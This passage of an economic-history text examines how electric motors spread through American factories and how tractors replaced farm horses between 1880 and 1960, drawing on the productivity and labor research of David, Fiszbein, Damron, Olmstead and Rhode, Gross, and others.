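Skilled work declined sharply even where factories installed no powered machine. Less skilled workers took a larger share of the time in about 36 percent of operations. Power raised the chance of this shift by 4 percentage points in the simple regression and by 10 with the same instrument as before. Factories used power in 55 percent of operations, so power explains only about 7 to 16 percent of the measured loss of skill (the upper figure is 0.101 × 0.553 / 0.357).

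Division of labor accounts for about 45 percent, though this too is only a correlation. A shoemaker had to learn the whole trade, while a factory worker could learn one or two operations on the job. Owners could divide the work this way without an engine, and some had begun to before steam was common.

Job titles are a crude measure of skill, however. The researchers classified anyone who made a product alone as skilled and a "machine hand" as semi-skilled, so some of the decline comes from these definitions. The weavers at Lowell would have counted as semi-skilled, yet they needed long practice to run three or four looms. The figures are better evidence that factories stopped needing all-round craftsmen than that factory work took no skill.

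Craftsmen such as blacksmiths lost work to factories. Two men in a blacksmith's shop needed 118 hours of labor to make a plow, which took 11 operations. A factory with 52 workers divided the job into 97 tasks, used steam for 72 of them and needed 3.75 hours of labor per plow. Blacksmiths who had made plows and tools turned to repairing them or went out of business, and by the end of the century the census of manufactures had stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry.

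## Electric motors in American factories, 1880 to 1930

American manufacturers first drove machinery with electric motors in about 1883, and by about 1918 motors made up half of the power capacity in their factories. Productivity grew fastest in the 1920s, about forty years after the first motors. Economists disagree about the reason for the delay. Some think manufacturers had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of motors, while others think most could not yet get cheap electricity.

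Most motors did work that steam engines or waterwheels already did, so this is mainly a case of one machine replacing another. The main exception was lifting and carrying, which people in steam-powered factories still did largely by hand.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine usually drove a whole factory. The engine turned long metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory. The belts between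 floors ran through holes that could let a fire spread.

The first manufacturers to use electricity kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms with electricity from a dam upriver. Electricity let factories use distant water power. It also suited small workshops, because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could burn as little as 1.5. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* reports that a common charge for electricity in 1891 was $6 per horsepower a month. At that price, a workshop could buy five horsepower for what it would have paid a man to tend its steam engine. Large factories usually found their own steam cheaper.

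In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric used 43 motors this way in its plant at Schenectady, New York. One department could run at night without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group. The short shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, where the machines would have been very awkward to drive with belts from a single engine.

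Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy accounted for only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a 25 percent saving lowered the total by less than 1 percent. Motors therefore had to do something that steam could not easily do. According to ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of electric motors, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established.

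That became possible with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts and belts disappeared. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, but the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. Together, the separate motors therefore often had five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same group.

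In return, owners could put machines wherever the work required, so materials could move straight from one step to the next. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, connect unit drive with single-story factories, which could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Machines also ran at a steadier speed because there were no belts to slip, and workers had better light.

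In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A gain of that size would cut the labor and equipment needed per unit of output by 17 to 23 percent, a far larger saving than any on coal. But Crocker was summarizing the experience of enthusiastic early users, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

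Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine concludes from engineers' debates and textbooks that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. One obstacle was that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. An engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

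### How fast motors spread

Devine's census-based figures measure the capacity of the engines and motors that drove factory machinery. The electric share is a percentage of all such capacity, including water power.

| Year | Steam engines driving machines directly (horsepower) | Electric motors (horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 4,581,000 | 16,000 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 8,022,000 | 475,000 | 5% |
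| 1909 | 12,026,000 | 4,582,000 | 25% |
| 1919 | 11,491,000 | 15,612,000 | 53% |
| 1929 | 6,857,000 | 33,844,000 | 78% |
| 1939 | 4,216,000 | 44,827,000 | 86% |

Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives motor capacity for some of the years between. Its totals include the engines that ran factories' own generators. Subtracting an estimate for those engines puts the electric share at roughly 11 percent in 1904, 38 percent in 1914 and 70 percent in 1925.

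The share leveled off at about 85 percent. It rose from 10 to 90 percent of that level between about 1902 and 1928. This 10–90 lag of about 26 years is close to the median that Greene and colleagues found across many technologies, and little more than a quarter of the lag for steam in Britain. The motor figures probably exaggerate the change in the 1920s, because they measure capacity rather than work done, and unit drive needed more motor capacity for the same work.

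Manufacturers also kept their old engines for a long time. The capacity of steam engines driving machines directly grew by half between 1899 and 1909, then fell by only 4 percent over the next decade. So until about 1919, most motors added to factory power rather than replacing steam engines. In the 1920s, steam capacity fell by 40 percent.

### David's forty-year delay

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification a standard example of slow technological change. In his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he asked why computers had not yet done more for productivity. He pointed out that about forty years passed between the first central power stations, in the early 1880s, and the large productivity gains of the 1920s. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, worked best in a new factory, and owners had little reason to replace an old one that still made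 money.

David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and in the other it had already been unusually fast in the previous decade. Such a broad change suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions in a few industries.

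David's main statistical evidence was that the faster growth was associated with an increase in secondary motors, which he used as a proxy for unit drive. The proxy is loose because the census defined secondary motors as those that ran on electricity the factory generated itself, and these could drive either a shaft or a single machine. By 1929, nearly two-thirds of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity instead. David and Wright add that capital productivity, or output per unit of capital, rose more in industries that electrified more. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates by David and others that attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification.

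David and Wright think that changes in the labor market explain much of the rest. After 1920, hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws in the early 1920s ended mass immigration. Workers stayed longer in their jobs, and employers became more selective about whom they hired.

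David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. Higher wages made saving labor more worthwhile. A stoppage at one point could disrupt a whole electrified plant, so employers had more reason to keep reliable, experienced workers. Separate motors also gave workers more room to specialize and use their own judgment. David and Wright note that industries with faster growth in output per worker tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If owners had only been replacing expensive workers with more equipment, the two would have moved in opposite directions.

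This is a plausible explanation for the size of the acceleration, but the causes are hard to separate using national figures. Wages rose, immigration fell and unit drive spread within a few years of one another, so almost any of them would appear to fit the timing.

As with steam, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower. In 1892 Westinghouse began selling the alternating-current motor, which was cheaper and needed little attention, and in 1895 large-scale generation began at Niagara Falls. The wait for the productivity gains was about 25 years if counted from Niagara, rather than 40.

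### Cheap electricity and old factories

The price of electricity is the main alternative explanation. David and Wright themselves say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices. Large steam turbines had made power cheaper to generate, and alternating current could carry it farther.

In 1907 states began to regulate utilities as monopolies with their own territories. David and Wright argue that this let utilities largely escape control by town governments, which made it easier to attract investment and build regional networks. Utilities helped customers use the power. Detroit Edison, for example, announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. Purchased electricity powered 36 percent of factory motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919.

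Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, make the strongest case that price and supply caused the delay. They studied American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940 by industry and county. Some industries, such as iron and steel, had used a lot of power before electrification, so they had more to gain from cheap electricity. The researchers measured how far these industries pulled ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometers of a large hydroelectric plant, then compared this with the same gap in counties farther away:

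change in log productivity since 1890 = γ × (industry's power use in 1890 × near hydropower) + industry effect + county effect + error

Here "near hydropower" is 1 for a nearby county and 0 for any other. The industry effect captures anything that helped an industry everywhere, and the county effect captures anything that helped all industries in a county. A positive γ therefore means that industries that used a lot of power gained extra productivity near hydropower.

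Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. Being near hydropower raised the first industry's output per worker by about 4 percent relative to the second by 1900, and by about 11 percent by 1920. When the researchers compared industries without using location, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, and that the long national delay came mostly from electricity being expensive or unavailable elsewhere.

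The result for 1920 is more convincing than the one for 1900. The researchers used a 1912 map to identify counties near the plants, so some of the plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used only plants that existed then, the estimates became much noisier but still showed gains by 1920. Motors also supplied only about 5 percent of factory power in 1899, so a 4 percent gain by 1900 seems large.

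The study also does not explain the acceleration of the 1920s. The advantage of being near hydropower stayed at about 11 percent from 1920 to 1940, so whatever raised productivity so quickly in the 1920s must have raised it about equally near hydropower and far from it. That is consistent with David's explanation that factories everywhere were changing to unit drive.

Reorganization probably also contributed to the early gains. Energy was a small part of costs in most industries, so cheaper power could not have raised productivity much unless manufacturers used it in new ways. Fiszbein and colleagues find that industries with cheap electricity soon used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider range of occupations. They argue that such changes were easier than David supposed. One of their examples is a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, which began running on electricity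 in 1894. General Electric designed motors for it that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any the company had built before.

Damron tests the question with records of individual factories in North Carolina. The share of cotton mills using electricity there rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. By following the same mills over time, Damron finds that electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. These gains most likely came from arranging the work better, since mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better products after electrifying, and added equipment and power explain little of the increase.

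Mills that used only electricity were also more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. Damron takes this as support for David's view that old equipment limited the gains. But the comparison does not adjust for lasting differences between mills, so the all-electric mills may have been more productive because they were newer or better run.

Damron's evidence on which factories electrified supports both explanations for the delay. Outside the cotton industry, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away. Cotton mills with steam engines were more likely to switch than those with water power, probably because the water-powered mills had already spent money on dams and waterwheels. That spending had also slowed the change to steam. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or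 individual owners, mainly because they had more capital.

The price and supply of electricity probably account for most of the delay before the First World War, especially for small manufacturers. Large manufacturers could generate their own, and in 1909 factories' own generators still powered 64 percent of motor capacity. The plant manufacturers already owned better explains why so many steam engines stayed in use until the 1920s. The need to reorganize factories seems to have affected how much manufacturers gained from motors more than when they first bought them.

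### Lifting and carrying

Replacing a steam engine with a motor did not by itself save any muscle work, but using motors to move materials could, because that task still took a great deal of labor in mechanized factories. Damron cites a 1934 estimate by the economist Harry Jerome that handling materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. At a meeting of electrical engineers in 1895, one speaker said that workers often spent longer putting pieces into machines and taking them out than the machines spent cutting them.

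Shafts and belts had kept overhead cranes out of most parts of a factory. Once owners removed the shafts and belts, small electric cranes could lift heavy pieces almost anywhere. Workers could also take portable electric tools to a large object such as a locomotive, instead of moving the object to a machine. Later, factories used battery-powered forklifts.

Owners eliminated some of the carrying, without using machines to do it, by arranging their equipment in the order of the work. Suppose handlers made up 20 percent of a factory's workers and a new layout halved the handling. The factory could make the same goods with 10 percent fewer people, which would raise output per worker by about 11 percent. That gain is close to Damron's estimate for cotton mills.

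There is no good count of how many handlers lost their jobs. Damron's wage data are consistent with less demand for unskilled labor but do not identify occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues find that cheap electricity increased the share of low-skilled workers, mostly in production. Motors and better layouts clearly displaced some carrying tasks, but the workers who did them may have found other work in the same factories.

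### Jobs and pay

In American manufacturing as a whole, output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929 while total hours worked fell by 5 percent. In the previous decade, output had risen by 41 percent and hours by 25 percent. Factories quickly learned to produce more with less labor in the 1920s, but these figures do not measure how much of the change came from electricity.

Fiszbein and colleagues find that, on average, electrification increased both output and employment. Where an industry's firms in a county were small in 1890, output and employment grew, but where they were large, productivity rose and employment did not grow reliably. The researchers suggest that large firms faced less competition and could keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices and selling more, but they had no price data to test this directly. Damron finds no significant change in employment at North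 Carolina cotton mills that electrified.

Electrification benefited some workers more than others. In the cotton mills, pay rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and 3.5 percent for the best-paid women, while the lowest wages did not change. In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories paid about 16 percent more on average, though labor received a smaller share of the value of their output. The pay difference was smaller when Damron followed the same factories over time, so some of the 16 percent probably comes from other differences between the factories that chose electricity and those that did not.

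Fiszbein and colleagues find that electrification reduced the share of craftsmen and increased the share of less skilled production workers. This is compatible with Damron's results, because a factory can employ fewer craftsmen and still pay its best remaining workers more.

Electrification also affected people who had never worked in a factory. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020) studied how high-voltage power lines changed the work of American men between 1910 and 1940. They used the land's suitability for hydroelectric plants as an instrument for where the lines went. They estimate that electrification raised the share of men working as operatives, mostly semi-skilled factory workers, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county and lowered the share working as farmers by 2.9 points.

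By their calculation, this accounts for more than half of the national increase in operatives and about a quarter of the decline in farmers. As with steam in France, some of the local gain may have been business taken from factories elsewhere. Only about a tenth of farms had electricity in 1930 and a third in 1940, so most men who left farming probably left because factories offered them work, and few because electric machines had taken over their tasks.

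## Tractors and draft horses on American farms, 1910 to 1960

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, almost 150 years after Watt patented his improved steam engine. By 1960 it had fallen below 3 million. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) shows that the number of working animals off farms fell much sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, as trucks and cars took over hauling and travel. In 1925 only about 7 percent of farms had a tractor.

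The gasoline engine replaced the delivery horse long before it replaced the plow horse. Economists have blamed the delay on small farms, scarce credit, cheap horses, low wages and the limits of early tractors.

### Why steam failed in the field

American farmers, like those in England, used steam mostly for threshing, where the engine could stand still. The Henry Ford's *Emergence of the Tractor* dates the J. I. Case company's portable steam engine to 1869.

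Plowing was a much bigger job, taking about 60 percent of the power needed in a year to grow wheat, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. But a plowing engine had to cross soft ground, and steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds even with an empty boiler. They sank into all but the driest soils, and they could explode. British engineers had avoided the weight problem by parking the engine at the edge of the field and pulling the plow across with a wire rope. Farm Collector reports that this equipment cost as much as $30,000 and that few American farmers bought it. History Nebraska's *Tractor vs. Horses* says even ordinary steam tractors were too expensive for most farmers.

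Manufacturers built fewer than 2,000 steam tractors a year in the 1890s and about 4,000 a year in the following decade. Over the same period, farms added far more horsepower in animals than in steam.

Even a cheaper steam tractor would have saved most farmers little. Many kept one or two extra horses just for plowing and needed the others all year for planting, cultivating, mowing and hauling. An engine that could only plow was therefore worth buying only if it cost less than the one or two horses it replaced. This is one reason contractors did more than half of all steam plowing in the western United States and Canada in 1905–09.

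### From plowing machine to general-purpose tractor

The first gasoline tractors, sold from 1902, were nearly as heavy as steam tractors. A small model called the Bull appeared in 1913, and in 1917 Henry Ford introduced the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor. By then the average tractor weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. In 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395.

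The Fordson plowed well, but it was too low to cultivate corn or cotton. Farmers had to weed between the rows while these crops grew, and a Fordson would have crushed the plants. A corn farmer who bought one still needed horses for much of the summer.

International Harvester began work on a more versatile tractor around 1919. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) describes how the company's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding it, and how its president overruled them. The company built the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in small numbers in 1924 and sold it widely from 1925. It stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows. It could plow, cultivate and pull harvesting equipment.

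Other improvements let tractors do more of the horse's work. A power take-off, a shaft turned by the tractor's engine, let the tractor run a mower or harvester while pulling it. In 1927 Deere introduced a power lift, so the driver no longer had to raise the plow by hand at every turn. Rubber tires arrived in 1932 and made tractors useful for hauling on roads and between scattered fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. In the late 1930s Ford adopted Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, a hydraulic system that kept the plow level over uneven ground.

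Smaller changes, such as better air filters, made tractors last longer. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, told Olmstead and Rhode that before the filters improved, his tractors lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Buyers also switched to general-purpose tractors. Conventional models fell from about 92 percent of tractors sold to American buyers in 1925 to about 4 percent in 1940, while general-purpose models rose to 85 percent. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse.

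### How long the change took

Olmstead and Rhode estimated the pulling power of all the tractors and working animals on American farms. The table shows their estimates, along with the share of farms that had tractors and the share that had working animals.

| Year | Animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules |
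|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% | about 93% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% | 80% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% | 72% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% | 54% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% (1959) | 31% (1959) |

Tractors' share of power on American farms rose from 10 to 90 percent between about 1919 and 1952. This took about 32 years, somewhat longer than the 26 years for electric motors in factories and about a third as long as the same rise took for steam in Britain.

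Tractors supplied half of all pulling power by about 1934, but animal power did not fall to half its 1920 level until about 1945, and it took until about 1951 for half of all farms to have a tractor. Tractors reached half of the total so early because they added a great deal of power that farms had never had. Total pulling power rose more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, while the area of crops harvested hardly changed.

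Most early tractor buyers also kept their animals. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. A quarter of all farms had no tractor, horses or mules, and many of these probably hired a contractor.

The South was the last region to switch to tractors. In 1940, 45 percent of farms in the states from North Dakota to Missouri had a tractor, compared with under 4 percent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. White links the first spread of tractors in the South to a smaller, cheaper general-purpose model that International Harvester began selling in 1934 and that could replace the single mule on a small farm.

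### What the tractor could do

Gross argues that economists have paid too much attention to how many people use a technology and too little to how many tasks it can do. If tractors spread slowly because they could do only some kinds of work, wheat farmers should have bought them earlier than corn farmers, and the gap should have closed after the Farmall arrived.

Gross tested this with census data on 1,035 Midwestern counties, comparing each crop's share of farmland in 1925 with the growth in the share of farms that had tractors. The table shows how many extra percentage points of growth went with each additional percentage point of farmland under a given crop.

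| Period | Farmland in wheat | Farmland in corn |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–30 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1930–40 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

In a county with 30 percent of its land in wheat, tractor ownership grew about 13 points more in the late 1920s than in a county with no wheat. Corn made almost no difference until the 1930s, when the pattern reversed. Adjusting for farm size, debt, interest rates, climate and government relief spending gives similar results. The ages of tractors in 1940 are also consistent with this timing. The newest tractor on a farm was more likely to date from before 1930 in wheat country, and from after 1935 in corn country.

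This is good evidence that the tractor's design held back its spread, but Gross overstates the case in writing that tractors hardly reached row-crop farms before the 1930s because they could not replace horses there "at any price". In Iowa, at the center of the Corn Belt, 29 percent of farms had a tractor in 1930, more than twice the national share. Most tractors built by then were still of the older type. Corn farmers also had to plow, and many evidently found a tractor worth buying for that, even though they still needed horses to cultivate.

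The delay was also fairly short. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, 32 percent of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930 instead of 26 percent. By 1940 the difference would have almost vanished.

A general-purpose tractor might have come sooner if its makers could have kept more of the benefit. Gross points out that a better tractor also makes plows, cultivators and harvesters more valuable, and that some of the resulting profit goes to the companies that make those implements. A tractor company therefore has reason to invest less in a versatile design than the design's total value would justify. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the near-cancellation of the Farmall and Ford's apparent lack of any similar project.

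### Farm size and credit

Many economic historians have explained the delay with a threshold model, in which a tractor pays only on farms above a certain size. The historian Sally Clarke, whose work Gross summarizes, put this threshold at 100 acres for the Corn Belt in 1929 and found that only about half of the farms above it had a tractor. Clarke attributed this gap to a lack of credit and argued that price supports and government loans in the 1930s let more farmers buy tractors.

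Gross doubts that a shortage of credit was the main reason farmers were slow to buy tractors. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the leading buyers of tractors in the 1920s, even though wheat prices had collapsed and lenders were foreclosing on many farms. Ford and International Harvester both offered financing. By 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car, but only 25 percent had a tractor. This comparison makes a shortage of credit less likely as the main cause, though it doesn't prove that credit was plentiful, because a family may have wanted a car more than a tractor.

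Another, more basic problem with thresholds is that farmers could change the size of their farms. In one survey in the Dakotas, 44 percent of tractor buyers had added land, an average of 139 acres. Others plowed for their neighbors. In 1915–22, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it.

Even comparing costs per acre could be misleading. Two horses might plow an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but work too slowly to plow the whole farm before planting time. A tractor that let a family work more land without hiring help could raise their income even if it cost more per acre.

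Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to estimate how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. They measured ownership by its odds, the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised these odds by about 8 percent, and buying tractors in turn made farms larger. The logarithm of cropland per farm grew by 0.425 over the whole period and the logarithm of the odds by 4.26, so larger farms account for

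(0.796 × 0.425) / 4.26 ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent

of the growth in tractor ownership. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22 percent. Most of the rest appears in the estimates only as the passage of time. Olmstead and Rhode think much of it came from better tractors, which is plausible, but their data do not measure quality.

### Cheap horses

Olmstead and Rhode see another reason that horses lasted. Horses work for many years, so when farmers began to buy tractors, the supply of horses could not shrink as fast as the demand, and their price fell. After adjustment for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

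Feed also became cheaper. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and in 1915 horses and mules on and off farms together took the produce of 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million. The freed land could grow food for people, which held down crop prices, including those of oats and hay. Horses therefore became cheaper to keep for farmers who had not yet bought a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode argue that, by lowering feed prices, the rapid spread of tractors on the Great Plains delayed their adoption in the South.

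This would explain why so many studies have found little difference between the cost of tractors and horses. The price of horses kept adjusting until the two costs were close.

Horse breeders had to look further ahead, because raising a colt takes about three years and pays only if the grown horse will sell for more than it cost to rear. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of the sale price to the rearing cost "Dobbin's q", a pun on Tobin's q, the ratio of the market price of a company's assets to their replacement cost. Dobbin's q fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. By then animals made up only about 15 to 30 percent of the new horsepower farms acquired each year, although they still did most of the work. Measured by new horsepower, farmers chose the tractor in the early 1920s, and much of what followed was the gradual loss of horses they already owned.

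But horses' long lives explain only part of the delay. A colt born in 1920 was old by 1940, when the total power of farm horses and mules was still about two-thirds of its 1920 level. Breeders must have kept raising many colts, probably because farmers still needed horses for work that tractors did badly. Some farmers also kept old animals out of affection. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

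### A model without frictions

Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether the tractor's spread was slow at all, given what tractors could do and what labor cost at the time. In their model, farmers combine land, labor and pulling power. The pulling power comes from two sources, tractors and horses, and each needs labor to operate it:

z = [a × T^(−ρ) + (1 − a) × H^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Here z is total pulling power, T is the work done by tractors with their drivers, H is the work done by horses with theirs, and a sets the relative importance of tractors. The term ρ determines how easily farmers can substitute one for the other. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at −0.817, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − 0.817), or about 5.5. If horse work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to tractor work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 5.5 percent.

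This makes wages very important, because horses needed more labor. Suppose plowing an acre costs $2 either way. With horses, $1 of this is labor, and with a tractor, 50 cents. If wages double, the cost rises to $3 with horses and $2.50 with a tractor. Horse work is now 20 percent more expensive than tractor work, so the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by a factor of 1.2^5.5, or about 2.7. If wages halve instead, horses cost $1.50 and the tractor $1.75, and the ratio falls by more than half. (These prices are hypothetical, and the example ignores any change in how much labor farmers use with each.)

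Real farm wages barely changed from 1910 until about 1930, halved between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The number of tractors followed a similar course. It leveled off at about one million in 1929, began to climb quickly in the late 1930s, and passed 4.5 million by 1960. It would probably have grown faster during the Second World War if the government had not limited tractor production.

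Manuelli and Seshadri measured tractor quality by comparing the prices of models sold between 1920 and 1955 with their horsepower, weight, tires and other features. Their quality index more than doubled over the period, while the average inflation-adjusted price rose only modestly.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely reproduces the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960 when given actual wages, prices and tractor quality. When only wages are fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. When only quality is fixed, the shortfall is much larger. Manuelli and Seshadri describe wages as the more important cause of the slow spread, but these experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much to how many tractors farmers eventually bought. Wages better explain why purchases rose sharply when they did.

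The model leaves out several things that might have slowed farmers' switch to tractors. It assumes that farmers could rent any amount of tractor, horse, land or labor for a year, so nobody has to borrow the price of a whole tractor or worry that a farm is too small for one. It treats the improvement of tractors as given, so it can't be used to work out whether a good row-crop tractor could have come ten years earlier. It also uses a single measure of tractor quality for the whole country, although a Fordson was worth far more to a wheat farmer than to a cotton farmer.

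The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity to match farm output throughout. For tractors, only the path between those two dates tests the model. The model does worse on horses. It predicts a much steeper fall after 1940 than happened, which suggests that farmers gave up animals they already owned more slowly than costs alone would imply.

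Manuelli and Seshadri also find that horse prices had hardly any effect on the number of tractors, which seems to contradict Olmstead and Rhode. The two studies are easier to reconcile because Manuelli and Seshadri's experiment held constant only the price of the animal, a small part of the cost of using one. Olmstead and Rhode's argument also depends on cheaper feed, the largest expense, and the experiment did not test that.

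The evidence therefore suggests that what tractors could do was the largest factor in how fast they replaced horses. Tractors spread first to the farms whose work they could do, then to others as they improved, and fastest when labor became expensive. The last stage took longer because farmers already owned horses. Organized opposition seems to have had little effect. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, arguing that farmers who had once grown feed for their horses now had to buy fuel. But even in 1955, spending on tractors came to only about 6 percent of farmers' production and living expenses.

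### The hours saved and where the workers went

Tractors saved labor in the field and in the barn, where somebody had to feed, clean and harness the horses every day. Olmstead and Rhode estimate the total labor saved in two steps.

By 1944, tractors were saving 940 million hours of fieldwork and 760 million hours of animal care a year compared with 1917–21, a total of 1.7 billion hours. Figures for the years before 1944 come from the Department of Agriculture.

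For the years after 1944 they start from the extra labor that farmers would have needed in 1959 if each acre of the main crops had still taken as much work as in 1944. Work before the harvest would have taken another 1.55 billion hours. Olmstead and Rhode credit tractors with three-quarters of this saving and with none of the saving at harvest, which they leave to other machines. They also count the further fall in animal care, less the time spent repairing tractors:

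0.75 × 1.55 + 0.58 ≈ 1.74 billion hours.

The two steps add up to 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is the work of 1.72 million people, equal to 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

This is a cautious estimate. If tractors are credited with all of the hours saved before the harvest and a quarter of those saved at harvest, the total rises to about 4.35 billion hours, or roughly 35 percent of the fall in employment. Most farm workers also put in fewer than 2,000 hours a year, so the same hours represent more people. Historians also count farm workers in different ways. Manuelli and Seshadri count 11.67 million full-time workers in 1910 and 5.97 million in 1960, which is a smaller fall, and 1.72 million would be 30 percent of it.

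Many of these people were farmers and their families rather than hired hands. The average American farm had only about two workers throughout the period, including family members. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without tractors there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

The estimates of hours saved don't separate the people tractors forced out from those who left for better jobs. Better jobs seem to have been a major reason for leaving in the 1940s, because farm wages doubled, when they should have stagnated or fallen if tractors had mainly been pushing people off the land. Leaving was harder in the early 1930s, when farm wages halved and there was little work in the cities.

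According to White, many of those who left farming after the Second World War moved to growing cities and took jobs in manufacturing and services. Millions of others stayed in the countryside and worked off the farm, part-time or full-time. White gives no figures for how many went to each kind of work or what they earned. The horses had no other work to move to, and the economist Wassily Leontief later warned that the same could happen to human workers.

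The country as a whole gained a great deal. Steckel and White put the value of the tractor in 1954 at as much as 8.6 percent of national output, according to Gross. White himself estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955 without the tractor, though his estimate includes the self-propelled harvesting machines that grew out of it. Food buyers and city employers received much of this gain, while many small market towns on the Plains lost most of their customers and nearly disappeared.

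## Picking cotton and tomatoes by machine: labor supply and timing

In 1946 American farmers harvested about 90 percent of their small-grain acreage by machine but almost none of their cotton (Grove and Heinicke 2003, *Better Opportunities or Worse?*). Inventors had been patenting cotton pickers for almost a century. Once a reliable one went on sale in 1948, growers switched to it about twice as fast as they had switched from horses to tractors.

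Cotton and tomatoes also give unusually good evidence on whether farmers buy machines because workers leave, or workers leave because farmers buy machines.

### Why picking came late

Wheat in a field ripens at about the same time, so a machine can cut it all at once. Cotton bolls, the pods that hold the fiber, open over several weeks. A person can see which bolls are ready, pull out the fiber without the leaves around it, and come back later for the rest. Gas Engine Magazine's *The History of Cotton Strippers* describes two kinds of cotton harvester. A picker takes fiber from the open bolls and can go down the same row several times, while a stripper harvests everything in a single pass. Growers used strippers widely only in Texas and Oklahoma.

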